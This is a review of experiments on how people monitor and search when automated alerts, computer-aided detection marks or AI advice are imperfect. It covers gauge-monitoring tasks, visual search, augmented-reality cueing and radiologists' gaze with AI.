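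There are other reasons for caution. The published gaze shares add up to between 104% and 111%. Rescaled to total 100%, the gauges' shares become 12.5%, 5.2%, 10.4% and 16.7%, which leaves their order unchanged. Although 39 pilots volunteered, the statistical tests imply that about 30 were included in the analysis, or seven or eight in each group. The probabilities reported for the gauges match one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, only the drop under the perfect alert would be significant at the usual 5% level. A larger experiment was therefore needed to confirm that a miss-prone alert can take up more attention than it frees.

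### How people adapt to an alarm that misses faults

*Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) reports an experiment in which 65 engineering students, in five groups of 13, did three tasks at once. They kept a cursor centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and watched four gauges, for three blocks of 10 minutes. Each block contained 16 gauge faults. Four groups had a red light that came on when it detected a fault, and the fifth had no aid. The light never gave a false alarm, so its reliability was the share of faults it caught. The students knew that the light was imperfect but not how imperfect. If nobody responded to a fault within 10 seconds, the gauge reset itself without any sign that the student had missed it.

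| Share of faults the light caught | Faults the light missed, per block | Faults detected by student and light together | Light's misses that students caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light | – | 73.2% | – |
| 68.75% | 5 | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 4 | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 1 | 95.8% | 33% |

Onnasch and colleagues don't report the last column, which is calculated from the others on the assumption that students detected every fault the light announced. With the best light, for example, students added 2.08 of a possible 6.25 percentage points, or 33%. If they overlooked some announced faults, they caught more of the unannounced ones than the column shows. The figure for the best light is also based on only 39 missed faults across the whole group.

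Students with the two weakest lights caught the faults their light missed about as often as unaided students caught faults overall. Students with the best light caught only about a third of the faults it missed, but together the students and the light missed only 4% of all faults, compared with 27% for students working alone. The group with the best light therefore ranks worst when only the light's missed faults are counted and best when all faults are counted, although the four aided groups did not differ significantly in the share of all faults missed.

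The eye movements followed the same order. Students with the two best lights looked little at the gauges throughout. The 75% group looked at them somewhat more, and that amount also stayed steady. The 68.75% group looked at the gauges more with each block, as unaided students did, and looked less at the joystick task. By the end, this group was looking at the gauges as much as the unaided students, although its light still detected more than two thirds of the faults.

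Students with the weakest light looked at the gauges about as much as unaided students, even though the light missed faults at almost the same rate as the miss-prone drone alert (31% and 30%). The extra looking in the drone experiment may have been a chance result in small groups. It may also have come from telling pilots in advance that most of their alert's errors would be missed failures.

The groups differed in how much they looked at the gauges, but only when the light was off. When it came on, all groups looked at the gauges about equally, as Meyer's account predicts for an aid without false alarms. In later blocks, however, students with the two best lights looked more at the joystick task even while the light was on.

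Students also rated how reliable their light was. Those with the 93.75% reliable light put it at 87% on average, and those with the 87.5% light put it at 80%. They underestimated the light even though they had missed more than half of its errors, so an inflated opinion of it can't explain why they looked so little. It seems more likely that they found catching an occasional unannounced fault not worth looking away from the joystick task, since every glance away made their performance on it worse.

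The better lights let students look more at their other tasks, but this did little to improve their performance on them. Joystick error in the 68.75% group rose from 117.6 to 126.9 over the three blocks while every other group improved, and in the last block all five groups had errors between 124.6 and 129.6. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that students were already steering as well as they could, so looking more could not help them.

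Thirty minutes is a short time to form habits, but Onnasch and colleagues also review longer experiments. One, by Bailey and Scerbo in 2007, ran for three sessions of about 100 minutes each, with automation that caught 87%, 98% or 99.7% of failures. People monitored less well as reliability rose, and experience with the system did not correct this.

### Several aids of unequal quality

In both of these experiments, each person had only one aid to learn about. A control room may have dozens, some much better than others, and under the checking rule operators should look more often at the worse ones. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 participants supervise automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. If each display made the same number of decisions, the worst made six times as many errors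 as the best. Participants nevertheless divided their gaze about equally among the three throughout the experiment.

Reliability also had little effect on how well they detected failures, as one would expect if they looked at each display equally often. Their detection got worse when the workload was high, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people who monitor several automated displays start from a single level of trust in the whole system instead of a separate one for each part.

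Looking equally at every display might also be sensible when operators cannot yet tell which one is worst. They lose little by treating the displays alike, and learning the difference requires catching errors that are easy to miss. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, found a more worrying form of the same tendency. When participants monitored two drones, an unreliable one made them trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. This evidence concerns trust and actions, not gaze, but it fits the idea that a poor aid can use up attention that a good one should have freed.

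### One miss and one false alarm in 40 minutes

An aid with 60% or 70% reliability gives researchers enough errors to analyse, but few organisations would buy one. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, tested a more reliable system. For 40 minutes, 73 participants supervised three automated search feeds that made no errors apart from one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

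The difference between false alarms and misses makes sense if people mostly look when the aid prompts them to. A false alarm draws their eyes to the place where the error is visible, but a miss gives no prompt, so they catch it only if they look there on their own. Foroughi and colleagues found the same difference with much less reliable displays, so it does not depend on errors being rare.

Participants who detected the failures looked at the central feed more often and for longer. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern, measured from one minute before the failure began to one minute after. They may therefore have scanned more because they had noticed a problem. To show that broader scanning leads to detection, researchers would need to measure scanning only before the failure.

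Trust fell among participants who detected the failures and rose among those who did not, as Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop predicts.

### Trust and the amount of looking

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments with the gauge task. As expected, people with more performance-based trust, which is confidence in how well the automation does its job, looked less often at the task it was monitoring. Trust based on understanding how the automation works, or on what its designers intended it for, was not related to gaze in this way.

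The correlation does not show whether trust or looking less comes first. People with higher trust may look less, but people who look less also see fewer errors and so have less reason to lose trust. The trust ratings in the near-perfect experiment suggest that the second process is real. Drivers of automated vehicles show a related pattern. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), drivers with higher trust looked sooner, more often and longer at displays inside the vehicle, especially a tablet. The study warns that very high trust may draw attention away from the displays that drivers need for monitoring. The result is only indirect support because a vehicle that steers itself is not a decision aid.

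### Workload and where the freed gaze goes

The demands of the other tasks affect gaze even when the aid stays the same. Cui and colleagues analysed the gaze of students who all had the same false-alarm-prone light, while the difficulty of the joystick task and the number of radio calls varied. Students were less likely to look away from the joystick task when it was harder. An earlier analysis of the same recordings had found that they looked less at the gauges when demands were high.

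More radio calls had the opposite effect on scanning from a harder joystick task. When the number of calls in a 20-minute trial rose from 4 to 16, stationary entropy rose from 0.58 to 0.72 and transition entropy from 0.19 to 0.22, so gaze was more evenly spread and less predictable. Cui and colleagues argue that students had begun to check the radio panel in anticipation of the next call. Equally busy operators can therefore scan differently, depending on whether the work keeps their eyes in one place or requires them to look elsewhere repeatedly. No group worked without the light, so the entropy figures don't isolate its effect.

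In *When automation fails* (2025), Stasch and Mack counted fixations on every task. Each of 48 participants worked without automation, with automation that failed half the time, and with reliable automation. The automation took over the joystick task instead of giving advice, so it is a stronger form of help than an alert.

| Average number of fixations | By hand | Failing half the time | Reliable |
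|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick task | 476 | 465 | 234 |
| Gauges | 213 | 233 | 295 |
| Radio | 175 | 186 | 201 |
| Fuel | 345 | 366 | 513 |

Reliable automation halved the number of looks at the joystick task. Participants redirected most of those looks to the fuel task, and they did better on all three remaining tasks. When the automation failed half the time, they looked at the joystick task almost as much as when they did it themselves, and their other work did not reliably improve. Looking less at an automated task can therefore improve other work, although it did not in the experiments with drones and red lights. The difference may be that these participants no longer had to steer. An alert on the gauges removes the need for some glances, but operators still have the same manual work and much of the same mental work.

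Stasch and Mack also varied what participants considered important. They asked participants to put the joystick task first in simulated storms and to treat all tasks equally in good weather. Even with reliable automation, participants looked at the joystick task an average of 281 times in storms and 188 times in good weather. SEEV's value term can explain this difference. But after each trial, participants also received a score based on how often their gaze switched between tasks. In storms, they scored higher for switching less, so part of the effect may be training in where to look.

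### When an alert frees attention and when it costs attention

A false alarm is usually more noticeable than a miss, which might have explained the different reactions in the earlier drone experiment. In the most recent comparison of the two errors, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues made them equally noticeable for 68 participants, who used a collision-avoidance aid while monitoring a drone. Compliance was still higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one, although both aids lowered trust by a similar amount. The researchers did not measure where participants looked, so the gaze evidence on false alarms still comes mainly from the small groups of student pilots.

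An alert frees attention when it seldom misses a fault and the operator has other work that needs watching. In the red-light experiment, lights that caught at least 87.5% of faults let students check for faults less often throughout the half hour. With a light that caught 68.75%, this benefit had disappeared by the end. Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of 22 studies, which Onnasch and colleagues used to choose their reliability levels, found that an aid stops being useful below about 70% reliability, give or take five percentage points. This threshold should not be applied to every outcome, because even the weakest light, which had stopped saving attention by the end, raised the share of detected faults from 73% to 91%.

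As Meyer's account predicts, misses take up operators' attention while the alert is silent, and false alarms take it up when the alert sounds. False alarms also led the drone pilots to keep watching the gauges almost as much as they would have with no aid.

Reliable alerts also have a drawback, which is that people look at the display less and so are less likely to catch the rare faults the alert misses. People caught about a third of these misses, both with the best red light and with the near-perfect search feeds. The trade-off was worthwhile for the gauge faults, because the light prevented far more misses than it caused. It would be a poor trade-off if the faults that the aid misses were also the most dangerous, but none of these experiments gave some faults worse consequences than others.

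## Laboratory search experiments with marks on the image

An aid that misses the most dangerous targets can do more harm than one that misses a few at random. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) gave an aid of this kind to 16 people, half of them military personnel. Participants sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on three walls and looked for tanks, soldiers and land mines. Their glasses simulated a helmet-mounted display, which lays symbols over the wearer's view. For every tank and half of the mines, an arrow pointed towards the target and turned into a lock-on symbol when the target came into view. No arrows pointed to soldiers, but the arrows that did appear were always correct.

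One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device never had an arrow, but it stood out from the terrain more than the other targets did. The experimenters told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else.

Participants found mines much faster with the arrows, but they found about as many without them. They found the nuclear device, the most important target in the scene, 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, but only 53% when it was near a tank marked by an arrow. When they found it near a tank, they found it sooner, presumably because they had already turned their heads the right way to follow the arrow.

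Yeh and colleagues call this cognitive tunnelling. The more common term is attentional tunnelling, which means focusing on one source of information for so long that one misses important events elsewhere. The study's design allows other explanations, though. Tanks always had an arrow and soldiers never did, so part of the 19-point difference could be due to the tanks themselves. Each trial also ended once the participant had reported one object. Someone who followed an arrow to a tank had little time to come across the device, while someone looking for a soldier had to scan much more terrain before finding one. Participants may therefore have missed the device because the trial ended early rather than because the tank held their attention. Yeh and colleagues recorded head movements but not gaze, so they could not distinguish between these two explanations.

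### An aid that marks three targets in four

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is radiologists' term for software that marks suspicious places on an image. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, tracked the eyes of 47 novices as they searched images full of visual noise. Half of the images contained a target, and all contained distractors, items that resemble a target. The aid marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

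In the first experiment, the targets were hard to find. Observers detected 81% of them without the aid. With the aid, they detected 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. The total time they took did not change.

The aid still helped overall. Observers who used it found about 87% of all targets (0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 56%), six percentage points more than without it. This net gain combines a gain of 12 points from marked targets with a loss of about 6 from unmarked ones. If both detection rates stayed the same, an aid would have to mark at least 61% of targets for observers to find more with it than without it. In practice the rates would probably change, since people who know that an aid misses many targets have good reason to search the unmarked items more carefully.

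In the second experiment, the targets were easy to find but hard to identify, so a mark mainly helped observers decide what an item was. This time the aid did not improve detection, and it did not significantly reduce detection of unmarked targets, probably because observers could see every candidate without help and examined the unmarked ones anyway. In the first experiment, an observer who went from mark to mark could pass an unmarked target without noticing it.

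In real images, a faint lung nodule is like the targets in the first experiment, because the radiologist may never notice it. A conspicuous lump that could be harmless or malignant is like those in the second. An aid that marks both kinds could make radiologists worse at one kind but not the other, and an average over all cases would not show this.

### How much less of the image did they search?

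Observers with the aid may have missed targets because they searched less of the image. In the first experiment, whether they searched less depends on the radius of useful vision assumed around each fixation. With a small radius, observers covered 40.5% of the image with the aid and 42.4% without it. With a large radius, there was no difference. Large circles around neighbouring fixations overlap and fill the gaps between them, so they can hide small differences in where people looked. Wu and Wolfe's advice to trust relative coverage more than absolute coverage doesn't resolve this, because the relative coverage also changes with the radius.

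Even the fall in coverage measured with the small radius can explain little of the fall in detection of unmarked targets. If targets were equally likely to be anywhere, covering 1.9 percentage points less of the image would make observers miss about two more targets in every hundred, but their detection of unmarked targets fell by 25 points. Coverage also fell in the second experiment, where detection of unmarked targets did not fall significantly. Lower coverage is therefore weak evidence that an aid has made people miss targets.

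Observers may have looked at unmarked items more briefly, since total time did not change and the time spent on the marks probably came from the rest of the image. They may also have wanted stronger evidence before calling an unmarked item a target, which would be reasonable. The aid marked 75% of targets and 10% of distractors, so a mark multiplied the odds that an item was a target by 7.5, and the absence of a mark multiplied them by 25/90, or about 0.28. An observer with the aid would therefore have better grounds for dismissing a faint, unmarked shape than an observer without the aid who looked at it for just as long.

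### Do marks guide the eye or improve what it sees?

A mark might help by bringing the eye to an item, or by making the item easier to recognise once the eye is there. In *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) separated these effects by drawing a yellow box around every item. The boxes showed where the items were, but not which one was the target. In two eye-tracking experiments, 20 participants searched for a T among Ls on a noisy background. Each display had 24 items, and half of the displays contained a T.

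The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest Ts, which participants became more likely to fixate. Hulleman and colleagues conclude that the boxes directed attention to the items but did not help participants process items they were already attending to. For clearer Ts, the boxes did not improve accuracy, and in one experiment they slowed participants down.

This fits the contrast between the two CAD experiments, where marks helped when the targets were hard to find and did little when people could find them anyway. But Hulleman and colleagues boxed every item, so their participants had no unmarked items to neglect. An aid that marks only some items draws the observer's eye to those items, which leaves less time for the unmarked ones unless the observer searches for longer.

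### The chance that a target remains

Whether observers should keep searching depends on how likely it is that a target remains. Of 1,000 images, 500 contain a target, and the CAD aid marks it in 375 of them. If an observer has examined every marked item in an image and correctly concluded that none is a target, the image is either one of the 125 with an unmarked target or one of the 500 without a target. The chance that a target remains is therefore 125/625, or 20%.

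If only a tenth of the images contain a target, 100 of the 1,000 do, and the aid leaves 25 of these unmarked. The chance that a target remains is then 25/(25 + 900), or 2.7%. In general, if a share π of the images contain a target and the aid marks a share m of the targets, the chance is:

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)]

The formula does not depend on the aid's false marks, because an observer who has correctly rejected them learns nothing from them about the rest of the image. It assumes that observers never reject a marked target by mistake. In the first CAD experiment, observers missed 3% of marked targets, and accounting for these misses would raise the 20% figure to about 21%.

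The table shows what this means for someone who spends another 10 seconds (an invented figure) searching the unmarked part of each image and always finds a target if there is one.

| Images that contain a target | Chance that one remains after rejecting every mark | Images to search for each extra target | Search time for each extra target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5 | 50 seconds |
| 10% | 2.7% | 37 | about 6 minutes |
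| 1% | 0.25% | 397 | about 66 minutes |

With the costs used earlier to illustrate the checking rule, looking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 3%. An observer without an aid should search whether half or a tenth of the images contain a target, because both rates exceed that threshold. An observer with an aid should keep searching when half of the images contain a target, but the aid's information is a good reason to stop when a tenth do.

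### When targets are rare

The calculation predicts that people will neglect unmarked targets more when targets are rare. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tested this in an artificial task modelled on breast screening. An aid with simple marks again made observers more likely to miss unmarked targets, and this effect was larger when few images contained a target. The effect is in the predicted direction, but people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare and there is no aid, so the marks and the rarity may simply have given observers two reasons to stop searching early.

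Drew and colleagues also tried an interactive aid, which responds only when the user asks about a place. Observers using this aid did not miss more unmarked targets. One possible explanation is that when an aid marks everything it considers suspicious, the absence of a mark is evidence that a place is clear. An interactive aid provides no evidence about places the observer has not asked about, and no set of marks to check, so the observer has to search before the aid can help. But an observer who never notices a faint target cannot ask about it, so an interactive aid lacks the guidance that helped people find marked targets.

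In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) trained novices to recognise particular masses and had them search real mammograms. Participants missed fewer cancers when a CAD prompt correctly marked a cancer, but missed a large proportion when the prompt was wrong. In further experiments, where participants looked for a range of cancerous and benign masses, wrong prompts increased false alarms as well as misses.

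Kunar and colleagues had predicted this effect and call it over-reliance. The false alarms suggest that over-reliance involves more than where people look. A participant who only skipped the unmarked parts of a breast would miss more cancers but would have no reason to report cancers that were not there. Some participants seem to have judged harmless tissue suspicious because a wrong prompt marked it, which is closer to automation bias than to narrow search.

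The results on rare targets do not fully agree. Participants without an aid missed more cancers when cancers were rare, but this effect disappeared when they had an aid and a range of masses to find. This does not directly contradict Drew and colleagues, who looked at the extra misses among unmarked targets, not at how rarity itself changes misses. Still, rarity may not worsen search with an aid in every task.

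When targets are rare, stopping a search early need not be careless. As Kunar and colleagues point out, someone who answers "no target" without a full search will still be right on most trials. They cite eye-movement evidence that most misses in these conditions occur because people stop before they have fixated the target. They also cite evidence that people remain just as able to tell targets from distractors but become less willing to report a target. A missing mark could likewise lead people to look less and to require more evidence before reporting a target.

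### Following a cue to the wrong place

So far the main danger has been that people miss what the aid did not mark. Augmented reality, which overlays computer images on the user's view of the world, is a good way to study the opposite danger, that people accept whatever the aid points to. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 56 people search a room of 48 objects for one they had seen just before the trial. They searched unaided or with a headset that showed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target highlighted, or a picture of the target. The cue was always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other.

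A simple model explains why such cues help. If people inspect objects one at a time, they find the target on average halfway through, so their search time is:

a + nT/2

In this formula, n is the number of other objects, T is the time to inspect and reject one, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. Warden and colleagues estimated from an earlier experiment that a was 4.6 seconds and T was 0.33 seconds. With 32 other objects, an unaided search would take about 9.9 seconds. A perfect arrow leaves only one object to inspect, so the search would take a + T, or about 4.9 seconds. Nearly all of that time is spent confirming the object, so someone in a hurry can save more time only by confirming less carefully.

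The arrow and the map helped more than the picture, but when the cue was wrong, people followed the arrow, the most effective cue, with the least checking. In the earlier experiment, where cues were always right, the arrow saved about 5 seconds, the map 4 and the picture 1. The picture saved little time because people still had to search for a match, but it made verification easier because it stayed in view while they compared it with the object. People with an arrow had to rely on their memory of the target, and the arrow made it easier to skip verification.

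Warden and colleagues describe an earlier study of soldiers that fits this pattern. The soldiers had an 85%-reliable cue, shown either as an arrow in a headset or on a handheld display. The headset cue helped more than the handheld one when it was right and did more harm when it pointed at something that was not a target. Looking down at a handheld display and back at the scene takes effort, which may give people a moment to judge the cue.

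Adding a second cue can speed up search further. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, combined a cue for the target's general direction with one for its exact location in experiments on a desktop screen, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. People searched faster and more accurately with two cues than with one, but in the pooled data they made slightly more errors with two when the cues were wrong. Warden, Dawkins and Johnson (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing*, found that unreliable cues hurt performance about equally whether people had one cue or two, so a second cue may not make people much more likely to trust wrong cues.

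### How reliable is the tunnelling effect?

Warden's experiments also tested whether cues make people miss other, more important targets. As in the terrain experiment, participants looked for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a rarer, more important target that was never cued. In all three experiments, participants missed the important target slightly more often when the routine one had a cue, but the difference was not significant in any of them or in the pooled data from about 120 people (p = 0.14).

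A non-significant result does not rule out a real effect, especially since the virtual-reality experiment included few important targets. But the pooled estimate was fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from one percentage point fewer misses with a cue to ten points more. That range is compatible with a moderate increase in misses, but not with an increase of 19 points, as in the terrain experiment.

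Differences in the task might explain the gap. In the headset experiment by Warden, Dawkins and Johnson, participants could select both a routine object and the important one on the same trial, so finding one did not end their search. In the terrain experiment, reporting one object ended the trial. If early stopping caused most of the harm there, an aid should do much less harm when people can keep searching after their first find. Running the terrain task with both rules could test this directly.

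Expectation may matter too. For a doctoral thesis at Flinders University in Australia, *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) had participants play a video game in which they watched a scene from a military lookout and clicked on threats. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something plainly visible while attending to something else. Nicoll measured it by how often participants missed a rare threat that was never cued.

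In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly. Cues helped people find the common threats and drew much more attention to them, but did not reliably make people miss the rare one. In the second, the rare threat appeared only once for each person, and people with cues missed it more often than those without. A third experiment, in virtual reality, found a similar pattern with informative cues.

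People who have already met several uncued threats know to look for more, unlike people who have met none. Researchers repeat a rare event because one event per person gives them very little data, but the repetition may remove the effect they want to measure. Baggage screeners differ in this experience too, since some see practice threats every day and others have worked for years without seeing a bomb.

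Nicoll's second experiment also included uninformative cues, which did not help people find the threats but still increased inattentional blindness. The odds of finding something elsewhere cannot explain this, because an uninformative cue does not lower them. Nicoll suggests that such cues add visual clutter. In virtual reality, however, people with uninformative cues performed more like those with no cue, so clutter probably does not have the same effect on every display.

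### Is narrower search a mistake?

The figures from the first CAD experiment allow a rough test of whether observers gave up too easily. Without the aid, observers missed 19% of targets. Of every 100 images, 50 had no target and 9.5 had one that they missed, so 16% of the images where they found nothing did contain a target. With the aid, they missed about 13% of targets overall, and about 12% of the images where they found nothing contained a target.

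Observers with the aid therefore accepted a lower risk of leaving a target behind than they had without it. They missed 44% of the unmarked targets, but could have missed 67% before the risk returned to the original 16%, so they searched the unmarked items more thoroughly than their own unaided standard required. This calculation leaves out false alarms. It also does not show that observers divided their time well, since they might have found more targets by spending less time on marked items and more elsewhere. But it does show that observers can miss many more unmarked targets without being less careful overall.

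The defence is weaker when the unmarked target matters more than the marked ones. In the terrain experiment, a nuclear device appeared on one trial in ten, and the instructions gave it top priority. If missing it was far worse than missing a tank, participants should have kept looking after they found the tank. They may have treated a missed device like any other miss, because novices in a laboratory have little to lose from missing a target. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of how carefully radiologists would search for a real cancer.

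The remaining-target calculation also treats all targets alike, while a real aid may miss some kinds much more often than others. Suppose three quarters of the targets are of a common type, of which the aid marks 95%, and the rest are of an unusual type, of which it marks 15%. It still marks 75% of all targets, but 85% of the unmarked targets are of the unusual type. An observer who knew this could safely spend less time looking for the common type but should spend more looking for the unusual one, even though the overall odds of a remaining target had fallen. Yeh and colleagues' participants could have learned a simple version of this, because the nuclear device never had an arrow, but they still found it less often near a tank that had one.

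## Clinical reader studies with current AI

Radiologists have searched thousands of images without help and know how a missed cancer can harm a patient, so they might be less drawn to a mark than the novices in these laboratory experiments. Most reader studies with AI record only decisions and reading times. A few recent ones also track gaze, but their results conflict on whether advice narrows the search.

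### A narrower search of the breast

The 12 radiologists in the mammography study by Gommers and colleagues came from 10 institutions and had 4 to 32 years of experience. In each condition, with the AI and without it, they made 900 readings of women who had cancer and 900 of women who did not.

| Average | Without AI | With AI | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the breast | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
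| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | No |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of cancers that readers catch against the share of healthy women they recall, as the level of suspicion they require for a recall varies. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen woman without cancer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Radiologists ranked about 3 in 100 such pairs incorrectly with AI, compared with 7 without AI.

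Their recall decisions improved less clearly. With AI, they recalled women with cancer in 50 more of the 900 readings and healthy women in 19 fewer, but either difference could be due to chance.

With AI, the area of the breast that radiologists looked at fell by about a seventh, and they looked at the lesion for a second longer. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, but average reading time did not fall. The radiologists may have looked at fewer places in the rest of the breast for just as long, or spent some of the time on the AI's marks and scores. They did not look at the lesion any sooner with AI, probably because they often found it before they switched the marks on.

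Gommers told RSNA that low scores seemed to reassure radiologists, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look. Reassurance cannot fully explain the lower coverage, because AuntMinnie describes an examination in which one radiologist's coverage fell from 8.5% to 6.3% even though the AI correctly rated the woman, who had invasive cancer, as very high risk. A radiologist who has found one cancer will recall the woman for more tests anyway, so has less reason to search the rest of the breast.

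In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Jeremy Wolfe pointed out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists who used it. So on these images, the radiologists lost more by overruling correct advice than they gained by catching the AI's errors.

### A wider search of the lungs

Matsumoto and colleagues found that coverage rose when radiologists were shown boxes from a simulated AI. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which contained a single nodule or mass. The researchers set the simulated AI to mark 80% of the nodules correctly and to leave 80% of the normal images unmarked, and they told the radiologists these figures.

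The main analysis covers the 96 correctly boxed nodules. With boxes, the radiologists first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, dwelt on it 1.3 seconds longer and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image. Their coverage of the lungs rose by 10.5 percentage points. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly". All three radiologists also found more of these nodules with boxes (between 83% and 99%) than without (between 64% and 82%).

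### Why coverage moved in opposite directions

Part of the conflict may come from how Matsumoto and colleagues measured coverage. They counted everything within 50 pixels of the gaze path, including areas the eye only crossed in a jump. A radiologist who looks back and forth between a box and the opposite lung therefore scores more coverage without stopping anywhere new. The gaze path was 2,076 pixels longer with boxes, and that extra length, with its margins, could cover up to about 208,000 square pixels. If the X-ray filled the height of the screen and the lungs took up a third of it, the whole rise in coverage would be only about 73,000 square pixels. The measure could therefore have produced much of the rise, although it doesn't explain why the path got longer.

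Practice might explain that, since the session with boxes always came first. An appendix to the preprint by Matsumoto and colleagues allows a rough test because it includes normal images on which no box appeared in either session. The appendix's session headings seem to be swapped, since its figures for correctly boxed nodules match the main results with the two sessions reversed. The table below corrects this and shows each radiologist's median without the AI, then with it.

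| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time, nodule correctly boxed | 10.2 → 14.6 s | 4.4 → 5.2 s | 8.6 → 13.2 s |
| Reading time, normal image, no box | 10.4 → 17.6 s | 16.8 → 4.1 s | 9.9 → 18.5 s |
| Coverage, nodule correctly boxed | 68.0 → 85.5% | 46.8 → 52.9% | 62.4 → 73.9% |
| Coverage, normal image, no box | 74.8 → 84.1% | 58.3 → 50.5% | 72.8 → 84.2% |

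Radiologists 1 and 3 spent seven to nine seconds longer on the normal images in the first session, although they saw the same unmarked images both times. The increase was larger than on images with a correct box, so the boxes cannot have caused it. Their coverage of the normal images also rose, and compared with the rise on boxed images, it was about half as large for Radiologist 1 and the same for Radiologist 3. Either they were still learning the task, or they searched unmarked images harder because they knew the AI missed a fifth of nodules.

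Radiologist 2 did the opposite, spending a quarter as long on normal images when the AI was on and showed no box. That looks like reliance on the absence of a box. With only three radiologists, one person's way of using the boxes can greatly change the average.

Two of the three radiologists also covered more of the normal images, so the restriction to correctly marked nodules doesn't explain the conflict. The difference in task may explain part of the conflict. Unaided, the chest radiologists usually spent 4 to 10 seconds on an image with a nodule, compared with an average of 29 seconds for a mammogram, so they had more room to extend their search. Greater coverage may also help more in lung images than in mammograms. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, found a strong association between coverage and correct detections.

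The mammography result deserves more weight than the chest result, because it comes from four times as many readers and counts only places where the eye stopped. In both studies, readers looked longer at a lesion when the AI had marked it. The chest study is weak evidence that marks also make readers search more of the rest of the image.

### Advice in a panel beside the image

In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, 2024), dentists looked for tooth decay on X-rays. On some images, they could switch on an AI that highlighted decay and filled in a list of findings and a map of the teeth beside the X-ray. Their median gaze time on the interface rose from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds when the AI was available. Time on the X-ray rose from 49.1 to 54.4 seconds and total time from 87 to 109 seconds, but both of these increases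 could be due to chance.

The dentists therefore did not neglect the image to look at the panel. They typically searched on their own first, switched the AI on after about 44% of the viewing time, and kept it on for about a quarter of the total. Their eyes moved from the list of findings to the X-ray 912 times and back 896 times, compared with 131 and 127 times when there was no AI and the list was missing. They were probably checking the findings in some of these cases, but with a separate list, readers also have to look across to see which tooth an entry refers to. Castner and colleagues worry that such interruptions could slow down experts who already search efficiently.

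*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) studied AI advice given in the report form. Eight readers, from medical students to residents late in their training, reported on the same 35 chest X-rays three times. They first wrote free text, then filled in a form with a grade for each finding, and finally corrected a form that an AI had filled in.

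The AI raised the eight readers' agreement with a panel of experts from 0.60 to 0.71 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.81, so these readers also lost accuracy by overruling it too often. Khoobi and colleagues had told them the AI was a work in progress, and six said they had little trust in it.

Khoobi and colleagues found no significant difference in gaze between the empty and prefilled forms, but with so few people, the test could easily have missed a real effect. There may have been one among the four novices, whose average fixation time on the X-ray fell from 16.5 seconds with the empty form to 8.8 seconds with the prefilled one. The more experienced readers' average hardly changed (6.1 and 6.5 seconds). The image got about 74% of the novices' fixation time in both cases, so they looked at everything for less time and the form did not draw their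 eyes away from the image. Since the AI session always came last, they may also have become quicker through practice.

### Marks on moving images

A reader who lingers on a mark in a still image can check the rest afterwards, but this is harder with video. CT colonography uses CT scans to build a simulated flight through the bowel, in which polyps pass out of view. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an early eye-tracking study in which 42 readers watched 15 such flights, each with one polyp, with and without marks. With marks, the median time to the first look at the polyp fell from 0.58 to 0.48 seconds, and correct identifications rose from 74% to 87%. The marks also held inexperienced readers' gaze for longer. The researchers warned that a reader following a marked polyp might miss an unmarked one on the screen at the same time, but they could not test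 this with only one polyp per flight.

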